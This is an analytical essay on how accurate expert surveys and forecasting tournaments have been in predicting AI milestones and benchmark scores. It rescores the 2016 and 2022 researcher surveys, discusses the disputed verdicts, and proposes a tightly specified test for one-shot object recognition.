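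The successful networks used both layers, the first mostly for close neighbours and the second for wider gaps. Gatmiry and colleagues also found signs that the first layer gives the second an upper limit for the next number, which leaves fewer candidates. At typical gaps, the second layer gave the most weight to the right number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

More complicated solutions do not necessarily generalise better. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, networks that relied on one of their two layers did better on long lists than those that used both.

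These results nearly meet the milestone, because the networks learned only from sorted examples and handled lists many times longer than those examples. However, each network could sort only whole numbers from a fixed set. The milestone also requires the machine to sort "efficiently". A transformer compares each item with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. For 1,000 numbers, that is about a million comparisons, while a good sorting program needs about 10,000.

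### Does writing a sorting program count?

A current language model can avoid the problem by writing a short program that sorts a list of any length. If the milestone only requires an AI system to produce a sorted list, models met it years ago.

The survey's wording suggests a stricter reading, because the machine must learn to sort "without being given the form of the solution". In a note to the question, the organisers mention an earlier system that could sort long lists but was trained on step-by-step records of a sorting program, which contain a lot of information about the solution. A language model has had even more help, because it was trained on thousands of complete sorting programs.

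The survey has a separate milestone for writing Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard sorting method. Its description distinguishes writing code that sorts a list from "just being able to sort lists", so a program that a model has memorised belongs under the coding milestone.

Writing a program should count as generalising to longer lists if the model has to discover the sorting rule. For example, researchers could invent an arbitrary ordering of 500 made-up symbols and show the model short lists sorted that way. If the model worked out the order and wrote a program that sorted much longer lists, it would have applied what it learned from short examples to a new length, using the program only to carry out the method.

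### Learning a language from one document

The unknown-language milestone is modelled on the Rosetta Stone, whose Greek text helped scholars read Egyptian hieroglyphs. The language is difficult, but every word the machine has to translate also appears in the bilingual document.

The closest experiments use Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers. Very little Kalamang is on the web, so a language model has to learn it almost entirely from a grammar book that researchers include in the prompt. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

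A grammar book gives more help than the milestone allows. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) quotes an extract from one, in which the word *lengetat* appears in a sentence about gathering the people of a village. The book explains that *leng* means "village", that *-et* turns it into "villager", and that *-at* marks the object of the sentence. Another example adds the same *-et* to a verb meaning "to give birth" to form "birth parent".

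Someone who had only the sentences and their English translations would have to work all this out by comparing them. They might notice that *et* appears in words for people and guess what it does. They would then need more examples to rule out other explanations, such as the two words sharing some letters by chance.

However, models may not depend much on the explanations. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* tested the book's translated example sentences separately from the rest of the book and found that almost all of the benefit came from them. This is encouraging for the milestone, because a bilingual document consists entirely of translated sentences.

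The main reason to doubt that machines have met the human standard is that it is set by a team of experts, which is much harder to match than one learner. The experts would know how unrelated languages work and could check each other's guesses. The survey doesn't specify how long the team has, which could matter a great deal, because scholars took more than 20 years to decipher the hieroglyphs after the discovery of the Rosetta Stone. A fair test would give a model and several field linguists the same document in a language that none of them had studied, and the same text to translate.

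The subtitles milestone provides far more material, but the machine also has to divide a stream of speech into words, match them to the subtitles and work out what they mean. The last step is somewhat unclear because the milestone describes the films as having "subtitles in the new language". If the actors also speak that language, the subtitles are only a transcript, and the machine has to get the meaning from the pictures or from similarities to languages it already knows. The task is much easier if the subtitles are translations into English. The Kalamang experiments involve only written text, so they are weak evidence about either version.

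## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Only the 2016 survey is old enough for many of its forecasts to be checked. In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged which of its 32 narrow tasks machines had achieved. He counted 10, while respondents' answers implied about 9. The forecast total was close by his count, even though most of the individual forecasts for tasks of seeing and hearing were wrong.

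### How Levermore scored the 32 tasks

Levermore couldn't know what the leading labs could build, so he looked for announced systems and allowed a year for building them. He therefore compared what had happened 6.5 years after the survey with the chances respondents had given for 5.5 years.

Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing gave only the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, so Levermore had to assign probabilities to other years. He used the last probability reached, or 10% for years before the first answer. For speech in noise, the median answers were 10% at 5 years and 50% at 10 years, so he treated the forecast at 5.5 years as 10%.

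| Chance at 5.5 years, after rounding | Tasks | Tasks he judged met |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

He summarised the results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to task i, and oᵢ is 1 if machines achieved the task and 0 if they didn't. A forecast of 10% adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the sum if machines achieve the task, and only 0.01 if they don't. A forecast of 50% adds 0.25 either way. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

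For the 32 tasks, the sum is 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 0.01 = 6.8, and dividing by 32 gives a score of 0.21. Most of the error comes from the six tasks that respondents had considered unlikely but machines achieved, including writing simple Python code, answering open-ended questions and explaining a program's moves in a game.

### Is 0.21 a good score?

The score is slightly better than 0.25. Levermore moved all the dates and rescored the forecasts to find out whether respondents had been too optimistic or too pessimistic.

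| Dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 in his summary, 0.27 in the main text |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

The original dates do best, which suggests that researchers had the general speed of progress about right. The margin may be smaller than the table shows. Applying the rounding rule he describes to his published medians gives 0.24 for dates 1.5 times later and 0.25 for dates 1.5 times sooner. It is unclear why his figures are higher, but the order is the same.

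Levermore also tested whether respondents knew which tasks would come first. He shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once, at random, and the score rose to 0.31, but this shuffle was unlucky. Under the same rounding rule, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts. A forecaster who expected nine successes but didn't know which tasks they would be, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. There is therefore only weak evidence that researchers could tell the easier tasks from the harder ones.

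The rounding has little effect on the total. Levermore thought it was unfair to the respondents because it counts a forecast of 10% at 3 years and 50% at 6 years as only 10% at 5.5 years. Drawing straight lines between each task's three dates is fairer, and gives 9.2 expected successes and a score of 0.22.

The verdicts affect the score more. For a task with a 10% forecast, changing "unmet" to "met" adds 0.80 to the sum and 0.025 to the score, about as much as moving every date by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5 under the stated rule. Soon after publishing his verdicts, Levermore changed two of them, deciding that machines could explain their moves in games and that they had not beaten the best players at StarCraft 2. These changes raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

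He gave a 90% confidence interval for the number of tasks achieved of 7 to 15, and he described the analysis as a quick blog post. Since he counted only public achievements, his total is more likely to be too low than too high. He also warned that accuracy over five years may not carry over to forecasts for several decades.

### The four tasks of seeing and hearing

The same method gives a much worse result for the four perception tasks:

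| Task | Chance at 5.5 years | Levermore's verdict | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen objects | 50% | met | 0.25 |
| One picture | 10% | unmet | 0.01 |
| New viewpoint | 10% | met | 0.81 |
| Speech in noise | 10% | met | 0.81 |
| **Average** | | | **0.47** |

A forecaster who answered 50% for all four tasks would have scored 0.25. The respondents did worse because their dates for two of the tasks were too late. They thought it would take ten years for machines to have an even chance of doing the new-viewpoint and noisy-speech tasks, but Levermore judged that machines could do both within six and a half. Using linear interpolation instead of rounding improves the respondents' average score only to 0.40.

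With so few tasks, the result depends almost entirely on the judge. If the judge counts speech in noise as unmet, the average falls to 0.27. If the judge also counts the new viewpoint as unmet, it falls to 0.07, which makes the same forecasts look excellent.

Levermore had reasonable grounds for his verdict on speech, because Whisper had nearly matched professional transcribers in 2022. But that comparison did not test varied accents and noise together. The comparisons from 2024, which were not available to him, mostly support his verdict for one English speaker in moderate noise, but not for a room full of people talking.

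His verdict on the new viewpoint task is harder to assess because he lists it in his table as "Generate video from a photograph". The survey's task starts from a video and requires a 3D model, and the new video has to show the same scene. A program that animates a photograph needs no 3D model and can invent whatever the photograph leaves out. The label may be only careless shorthand, but a reader who relied on it would look for the wrong evidence. Neural radiance fields were the better evidence in early 2023, and they worked well only for surfaces that the video had covered.

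The forecast for unseen objects looks accurate only because a judge chose a standard between a loose and a strict reading of the milestone. If a useful but imperfect grouping is enough, "met" is defensible, but a system had arguably met the milestone by 2017, so the median date of late 2020 was three years too late. If "correctly" means nearly without error, and the machine must never have encountered the objects in any form, the milestone was probably unmet in 2023 and the median date was too early.

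The other six tasks on the list of ten average 0.13, which is much better but only weak evidence of skill. Three of them had forecasts of 50%, which score 0.25 whatever happens. The other three (subtitles, the random game and the unknown language) had low probabilities and were not achieved, possibly because no leading lab had tried them.

Of those six milestones, only sorting long lists counted as met, and that verdict is doubtful too. Levermore's evidence was a very fast sorting algorithm that uses a learned model to predict roughly where each number belongs. People had designed the method around that model, so they had arguably given the machine the form of the solution, which is not allowed under the milestone.

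### "Just right" in 2016 and wrong in 2022

The writer Scott Alexander gave the most favourable account of the 2016 forecasts in his article *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023). For each task, he compared the median year by which respondents expected a 50% chance of success with the year he estimated AI first achieved it. Six of the forecasts were too early and six too late, and he judged them "just right" overall. The only outcome outside the respondents' 90% confidence range was that no program had beaten the best human players at Angry Birds.

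His verdicts agree with Levermore's on every task but one. He counted writing a good high-school history essay as achieved in 2023, the year respondents had predicted, while Levermore had found no convincing example a few months earlier. If that task counts as achieved, Levermore's score for the 32 tasks worsens from 0.21 to 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time.

The tally of six and six was also provisional, because by June 2023 machines could have achieved a task forecast for 2026 early but could not yet have missed the date. Eleven of the tasks that Alexander marked as unachieved had dates from 2024 to 2026, so the forecasts for any that machines still can't do would now count as too early.

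Alexander praised the earlier survey but criticised the 2022 one, which asked a new set of researchers the same questions. He counted nine tasks that AI achieved sooner than they had predicted and none that it achieved later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance that AI would succeed so early.

AI had achieved some of those tasks before the survey began. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker, and three judges agreed that this met the milestone for winning the World Series of Poker. Respondents in 2022 forecast that milestone for 2027. They forecast the grouping of unseen objects for 2025, although Alexander dated its achievement to 2021.

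This is a serious objection to the verdict "just right". The 2022 respondents came from the same two conferences and had six more years of evidence. If the first group's accuracy reflected a real understanding of the field's direction, the second group should have done at least as well. Alexander also found almost no relationship between the order in which respondents expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

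However, his own verdicts are inconsistent on two tasks, again the new viewpoint and speech in noise. His table for 2016 lists them as achieved in 2021 and 2022, but his table for 2022 marks both as unachieved. If both are counted as unachieved, the number of tasks that beat their 2016 dates falls from six to four, and the researchers look a little too optimistic. If both are counted as achieved, 11 tasks beat the 2022 forecasts instead of nine.

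### Why did finished tasks get future dates?

Respondents may have read the wording more strictly than the judges did. Many of the tasks are vague enough to be read either way, and a researcher who knows how a grouping program fails may not accept that it groups pictures "correctly". But strict reading can't easily explain the poker forecast, or the prediction that machines would write a simple sorting program in 2025, when Alexander judged that they had done so in 2021.

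Respondents may also have doubted that the question was meant literally. Someone who sees an achieved task on a list of future ones may conclude that it means something harder. The answer format adds to the confusion, because respondents have to enter the number of years remaining. A few entered zero, but most people probably don't expect zero to be the answer.

Respondents may have given long waits for tasks already achieved because they suspected a trick or felt awkward saying "already possible". ChatGPT provided a way to test this. It came out a few months after the 2022 survey closed, and the judges ruled that it achieved five more of the tasks. Respondents had no reason to suspect a trick in those questions, since nobody had publicly achieved the tasks when they answered. By the survey's definition, the right answer for these tasks was also zero years, because OpenAI was evidently less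 than a year from having the system. The median answers were 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years, which are as long as the waits for tasks already achieved, or longer, so awkwardness is not needed to explain the errors.

The fitted curves can only produce future dates, which adds to the problem in the official results, but they are not the main cause either. Alexander used the medians of what people wrote, before any curve-fitting, and those were also years in the future.

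A plausible cause is that respondents didn't know about work in other subfields. Someone who works on image recognition, for example, may never have heard of Pluribus. Nobody seems to have checked whether specialists did better. The anonymised answers are public, so this might be possible, but probably few respondents were given a task from their own field.

The sample had also changed, with only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents of 2022 having answered in 2016. Grace and colleagues found that people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which may have made the dates too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, warns of the opposite bias, towards optimists.

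### Do respondents always give the same number of years?

Alexander favours the explanation that people without a worked-out view choose a wait that sounds reasonable. In any survey, they might answer six years for something that seems hard but not impossible. If so, the researchers in 2016 were lucky that the breakthroughs came about six years later.

The medians allow a rough test of whether respondents kept to the same calendar dates or gave a habitual number of years. Keeping to the same dates would have made each wait six years shorter in 2022, or zero if the date had passed, while giving a habitual number would have left it unchanged.

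| Task | Median wait in 2016 (years) | Median wait in 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen objects | 4.5 | 3 |
| One picture | 8 | 5 |
| New viewpoint | 10 | 5 |
| Speech in noise | 10 | 5 |
| Random game | 10 | 10 |
| Atari in twenty minutes | 5 | 5 |
| Angry Birds | 4 | 2 |
| Long lists | 5 | 5 |
| Subtitles | 10 | 6 |
| Unknown language | 20 | 10 |

Three of the ten waits did not change, so their dates moved six years later. The waits for the new viewpoint and speech in noise fell by five years, so their dates barely moved. Alexander found that the median date over all 32 tasks moved three years later in six years, halfway between these two patterns.

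That average combines two different groups of tasks. For nine tasks, the date forecast in 2016 had arrived by 2022, and these forecasts moved later by a median of 5.5 years. Forecasts for the other 23 moved by a median of one year. Most of the apparent postponement therefore comes from tasks whose forecast dates had arrived, where respondents had to choose between a new date and "already possible".

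When machines still can't do a task, it is sensible to forecast a new date, and even keeping the predicted wait the same can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks a breakthrough is equally likely in any year, with an even chance of one within five years. If six years pass without one, the odds for the coming years haven't changed, so the forecast should still be five years. This may fully explain the forecast for Atari in twenty minutes, but it doesn't justify the one for poker.

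Several of the nine tasks had not been publicly achieved by 2022, but it is hard to tell whether the dates forecast for them in 2016 were too early. AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind, outranked 99.8% of human StarCraft 2 players in 2019 but did not clearly beat the best. No program had won at Angry Birds, but leading labs had little reason to try. The forecast for folding laundry as quickly as a shop worker is more likely to have been too early, since many companies would like to sell a robot that can do it.

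Respondents' expected wait has not stayed the same for every question. According to Portfolio, the expected wait for human-level AI as a whole fell by 27 years, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in the December 2024 round.

Respondents in the 2023 round also seem to have noticed more progress than their dates suggest, since they put many of the finished tasks near the front while still giving them future dates. The chart that Grace and colleagues printed appears to run from the earliest date to the latest. If it does, eight of the first 12 tasks are ones that Alexander had judged met a few months before, compared with about four expected by chance. Simple Python code comes first, the history essay second and poker fifth. ChatGPT had been out for almost a year by the time of the survey. The form of the question and the fitted curves therefore explain more of the error in 2023 than in 2022,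 when the order was poor as well.

### The 2016 forecasts in October 2026

Ten years have passed since the first survey, so we can also check the fixed-years group's ten-year forecasts, which Levermore had to leave out. The table compares them with the fixed-probabilities forecasts, using his rounding rule at ten years. It needs no extra year for building because the last column covers what a leading lab could build, rather than what has been announced.

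| Task | Chance by mid-2026, fixed probabilities | Chance by mid-2026, fixed years | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen objects | 90% | 50% | Yes, unless the objects must be absent from all training data |
| One picture | 50% | 25% | Disputed: probably, but no direct test against people |
| New viewpoint | 50% | 50% | Yes for filmed surfaces, probably for a whole house |
| Speech in noise | 50% | 65% | Yes for one English speaker in moderate noise |
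| Random game | 50% | 25% | Disputed: yes for turn-based puzzles, unclear for fast 3D games |
| Atari in twenty minutes | 90% | 40% | Disputed: probably, but published tests allow two hours |
| Long lists | 90% | 50% | Disputed: nearly, if the machine must learn the method itself |
| Angry Birds | 90% | 90% | Unclear |
| Subtitles | 50% | 30% | Unclear |
| Unknown language | 10% | 20% | Unclear |

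The last three have too little evidence to score. For the other seven, the Brier score depends on how the disputed cases turn out:

| Verdicts on the seven tasks | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| All feasible | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| All except one picture and the random game | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| None feasible, on the strictest readings | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The middle row is the most cautious reading that still fits the evidence on each ability fairly well. On that reading, both groups did better than a constant forecast of 50%, and the people who named years did slightly better than those who gave probabilities for set periods (the fixed-years group). That order would reverse if unseen objects, Atari or long lists also counted as infeasible. The fixed-years framing generally produced later dates, which look a little too late so far, but seven tasks, four of them with disputed verdicts,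 are not enough to establish which framing is better.

The four perception tasks now score 0.19 under fixed probabilities, compared with 0.47 in 2023. Only the date of the check has changed, not the forecasts. The respondents scored badly in 2023 because they had given 10% to two tasks that Levermore thought machines could do. The same forecasts gave those tasks 50% by 2026, which scores 0.25 whether the tasks are feasible or not. A check at ten years can no longer show that a date was several years too late, so the better score doesn't cancel the earlier one.

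Angry Birds could most change how accurate the forecasts look, because both groups gave it a 90% chance. If it is feasible, they were right, and the one outcome that Alexander found outside their 90% range was not a miss. It seems likely to be feasible, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now work out unfamiliar puzzle games faster than most people who solve them. But those games move on a grid, while Angry Birds requires precise aim and a good prediction of how a tower will fall. A leading lab would have to enter the competition to settle the question.

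## Do forecasts about measurable tests do better?

Judges disagreed about whether machines could do several of the survey's tasks, and each disputed verdict changed how accurate the researchers looked. Surveys can avoid this by asking forecasters to predict the best score on a named benchmark by a named date. Forecasters can also see the current score before they answer, which should keep them from giving a future date for something machines can already do. These forecasts are easier to check, but they can still be badly wrong.

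### Two tests of perception and two of knowledge

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

Two of the benchmarks test perception. Something-Something v2 consists of short videos of people handling everyday objects, with labels like "pushing something from left to right". The labels don't name the object, so a program has to recognise the movement. The other benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and lorries. An attacker makes small changes to each picture to try to make the program misclassify it, and the score is the share of pictures the program still classifies correctly.

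The other two are MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |

Forecasters also gave a 90% range for each score. The MATH and MMLU results fell outside their ranges, while both perception results fell inside theirs, though some way from the middle. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But the results weren't fully independent, because better language models raised both MATH and MMLU scores.

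The forecasts for perception were much closer, and they missed in opposite directions. But an error of three points is only impressive if the score could easily have moved by much more, and two benchmarks over less than a year are limited evidence. CIFAR-10 under attack, which most directly tests whether a program still works when conditions change, was the only one of the four benchmarks on which progress was slower than expected.

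The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google system announced on the day the questions closed. Minerva raised the best score from 7% to 50% (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI Forecasting*). If the questions had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of far too low.

Low pay may have contributed to the errors, since prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. Hypermind also limited how wide a range people could enter. However, Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast with no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, and Minerva had reached that score by mid-2022.

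*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a larger tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Forecasters again expected too little progress on benchmarks, but they expected too much growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Only about 70% of the forecasts did better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

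Image benchmarks were among the biggest surprises in that tournament, so the small errors on Steinhardt's perception tests may not be typical. Forecasters came close on Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020), expecting 116 when the result was 118.29. But forecasting closed only four months before the result, which left little time for surprises.

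### Do experts beat superforecasters?

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics. Few work on AI. If general forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the field, they should do better than the researchers who answer ESPAI.

The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Participants made forecasts, argued with each other and then revised their answers. Some of the questions concerned the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

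In the first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. A system had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. Steinhardt attributes the error to superforecasters not taking into account Minerva, which came out around the time first-stage forecasts were due. The AI experts did better, perhaps only because they had seen the news. After the discussions, their median forecast for 2024 was 80%.

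When Steinhardt ranked the forecasts in 2023, he put Metaculus and himself first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The results for 2024 didn't exist yet, so he judged the forecasts for that year against Metaculus' latest forecasts.

The full results are less favourable to the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Both groups clearly beat educated members of the public, but both underestimated progress in AI, which suggests that replacing ESPAI's researchers with superforecasters wouldn't remove the bias. The questions also covered subjects such as climate technology, so the overall result doesn't rule out a small advantage for AI experts on AI benchmarks.

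### A standing panel of experts

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) new questions every month. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

Twenty of LEAP's industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. They make up about 6% of its experts. LEAP therefore includes some of the people ESPAI probably misses, but too few to affect a median much.

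In the first three rounds, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and tended to expect less progress where they differed. By spring 2026, the order of the groups had changed on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public.

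An expert's profession seems to make little difference to their forecasts. The Institute compared the four professions in pairs on each question and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold, so any real differences are probably small. Individual experts disagree much more. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

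Early evidence suggests that this panel is also too cautious about benchmarks. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced a competitive programming test of the same name, reported that the best model solved none of the test's hard problems. The median expert expected AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from later results that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

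Forecasts about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, may show the same pattern. Only 23% of the experts expected the best AI systems to solve nearly all of its problems by the end of 2030. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score rose from 2.0% to 40.7% over roughly the year to the end of 2025, although part of that rise came before the experts answered.

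A third example is also inconclusive. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a person about 1.5 hours. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs the test, had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was below the forecast, but more than seven months of the year remained.

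The questions the Institute has highlighted mostly concern mathematics, programming, science and the economy, so they provide little evidence about the survey's perception tasks. The closest question is about driverless cars, which the median expert expected to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. But that share depends on regulation and the number of cars as well as perception.

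Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) is a better example for unfamiliar tasks. It concerned the winning score in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition, which came directly from a public leaderboard.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The most encouraging results come from a survey that AI Digest, a publication about AI, ran at the turn of 2025. Its 421 respondents mostly came from its newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI published an analysis of their forecasts for the end of 2025:

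| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in Python software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very difficult mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

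The respondents foresaw most of the change, predicting about 74% of the actual rise on OSWorld and 57% on Cybench, compared with only 13% in Steinhardt's 2022 forecast for MATH. It helped that OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%, around the time of the survey. OSWorld is the closest of the five benchmarks to a test of perception, since the system has to work out what is on a screen.

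People who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the accuracy. The same respondents did much worse on effects outside the laboratory. They forecast combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for three leading AI companies, which actually reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

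None of these surveys shows that asking about a measurable test, rather than a described task, makes people's forecasts more accurate. AI Digest's respondents forecast one year ahead, while ESPAI's forecast five, ten or twenty years ahead, and the two surveys asked different people. A fair test would randomly split one group in half, then ask one half about a described task and the other about a matching benchmark, with the same deadline.

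### What goes wrong with scores

A published score can be misleading even if nobody disputes it. Forecasters expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty problems explained it, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty.

A later audit weakens that argument. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a program that fixed every fault correctly might score only about 84%. The forecasters may therefore have been partly right about the ability even though they were wrong about the test.

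Scores also depend on the rules. In 2023 the best MATH score under the rules of Steinhardt's contest was 69.6%. The paper that reported it also included a method that scored about ten points higher, but that method used training data the rules forbade. Soon afterwards GPT-4 reached 84.3% using a program to run calculations, which the rules also forbade. The higher figure is more useful for judging whether AI could solve such problems by any means.

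*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) points to companies' financial incentive to exaggerate results and to evidence that some models had memorised test material. It introduces ForecastBench, which tests models on questions about future events, so the answers can't be in the training data. Other benchmarks keep their problems secret or replace them regularly.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which makes even honest ones poor subjects for a ten-year forecast. By contrast, recognising a platypus after seeing one picture means the same in 2026 as it did in 2016.

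However, someone has to judge whether the described task has been achieved, and the scorer of the 2016 survey admits in his post for Rethink Priorities that his verdicts were "somewhat subjective". As a compromise for questions without a clean score, *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council" that agrees to decide the outcome. If forecasters know the judges and their standard in advance, they can at least forecast the same event.

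### Questions that the panel will settle itself

LEAP uses its own panellists as judges. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, develops new cancer cures and outperforms any human software engineer. Panellists estimate what share of the panel will say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matches what happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow.

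The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Critics objected, and the Institute corrected its report in November 2025. The blogger titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the wording was confusing from the start.

The difference matters because experts with very different beliefs can give the same answer. One expert might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of panellists will call it rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panellist will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that none will. Both could answer 23%, but the second could also answer 0%, because that is the most likely share. The average of such answers isn't the probability of any particular event.

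The choice of scenarios causes another problem, because panellists who expect less progress than the slow scenario describes can still only choose "slow". A reader commenting on titotal's article thought that even this scenario might be more optimistic than many panellists expected.

The panel's 2026 question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is clearer because it asks for the probability of one event, namely that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put this at 80%. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065.

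The experts' forecasts imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because they give an 80% chance that it happens at all and a 50% chance that, if it does, it happens by 2050. A straight line between the two dates puts an even chance later, at about 2057. This is approximate, because it combines medians that may come from different people. It is also unclear who will vote, since the Institute plans to run the panel only until 2028.

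The Institute's summaries have caused another dispute. In February 2026 it reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report "tells a very different story from the summary". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is another reason to read the exact question before quoting a result.

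### The one-picture milestone as a question with an answer

A better question about recognising objects after one picture would keep the comparison with a typical person and fix everything that the survey leaves to the respondent. It could read:

> In a test in November 2028, will any AI system recognise new objects from one photograph at least as accurately as the median adult?

These rules would settle the answer:

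| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 200 objects that designers make for the test, with no pictures or designs published beforehand |
| Example | one labelled photograph of each object |
| Test photographs | ten for each object, in homes, streets and countryside: five show the object and five show a similar one instead |
| Answer | "present" or "absent" for each photograph |
| Human baseline | 300 adults from the general public, each tested on 20 random objects, with no time limit and a bonus for accuracy |
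| Threshold | accuracy on all 2,000 photographs at least equal to the median person's, which the organisers publish before testing any machine |
| Permitted help | any software and any training on other objects, but no human help during the test |
| Entries | two systems from each lab, plus the five leading models on public sale |
| Disputes | three judges, named in advance, who rule only on faulty photographs and broken rules |
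| Deadline | result published by 31 December 2028; if there is no test, the question is void |

The last rule covers a problem in the AI Digest survey. One question was about OpenAI's rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category during the year, so the question had no answer.

Each object would have 30 human participants on average, enough to show which objects are hard for people too. Photographs of the same object are not independent, so 2,000 of them give less information than they seem to. If *m* is the number of photographs per object and ρ is the correlation between results for the same object, the equivalent number of independent photographs is

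n = 2,000 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ten photographs and a correlation of 0.2, n is about 714, so the margin of error for a system with a true accuracy of 85% would be about ±2.6 percentage points. A system exactly as good as the median person could therefore easily pass or fail by luck. Setting the threshold three points higher would make a pass more convincing, but the question would then be whether machines are better than people.

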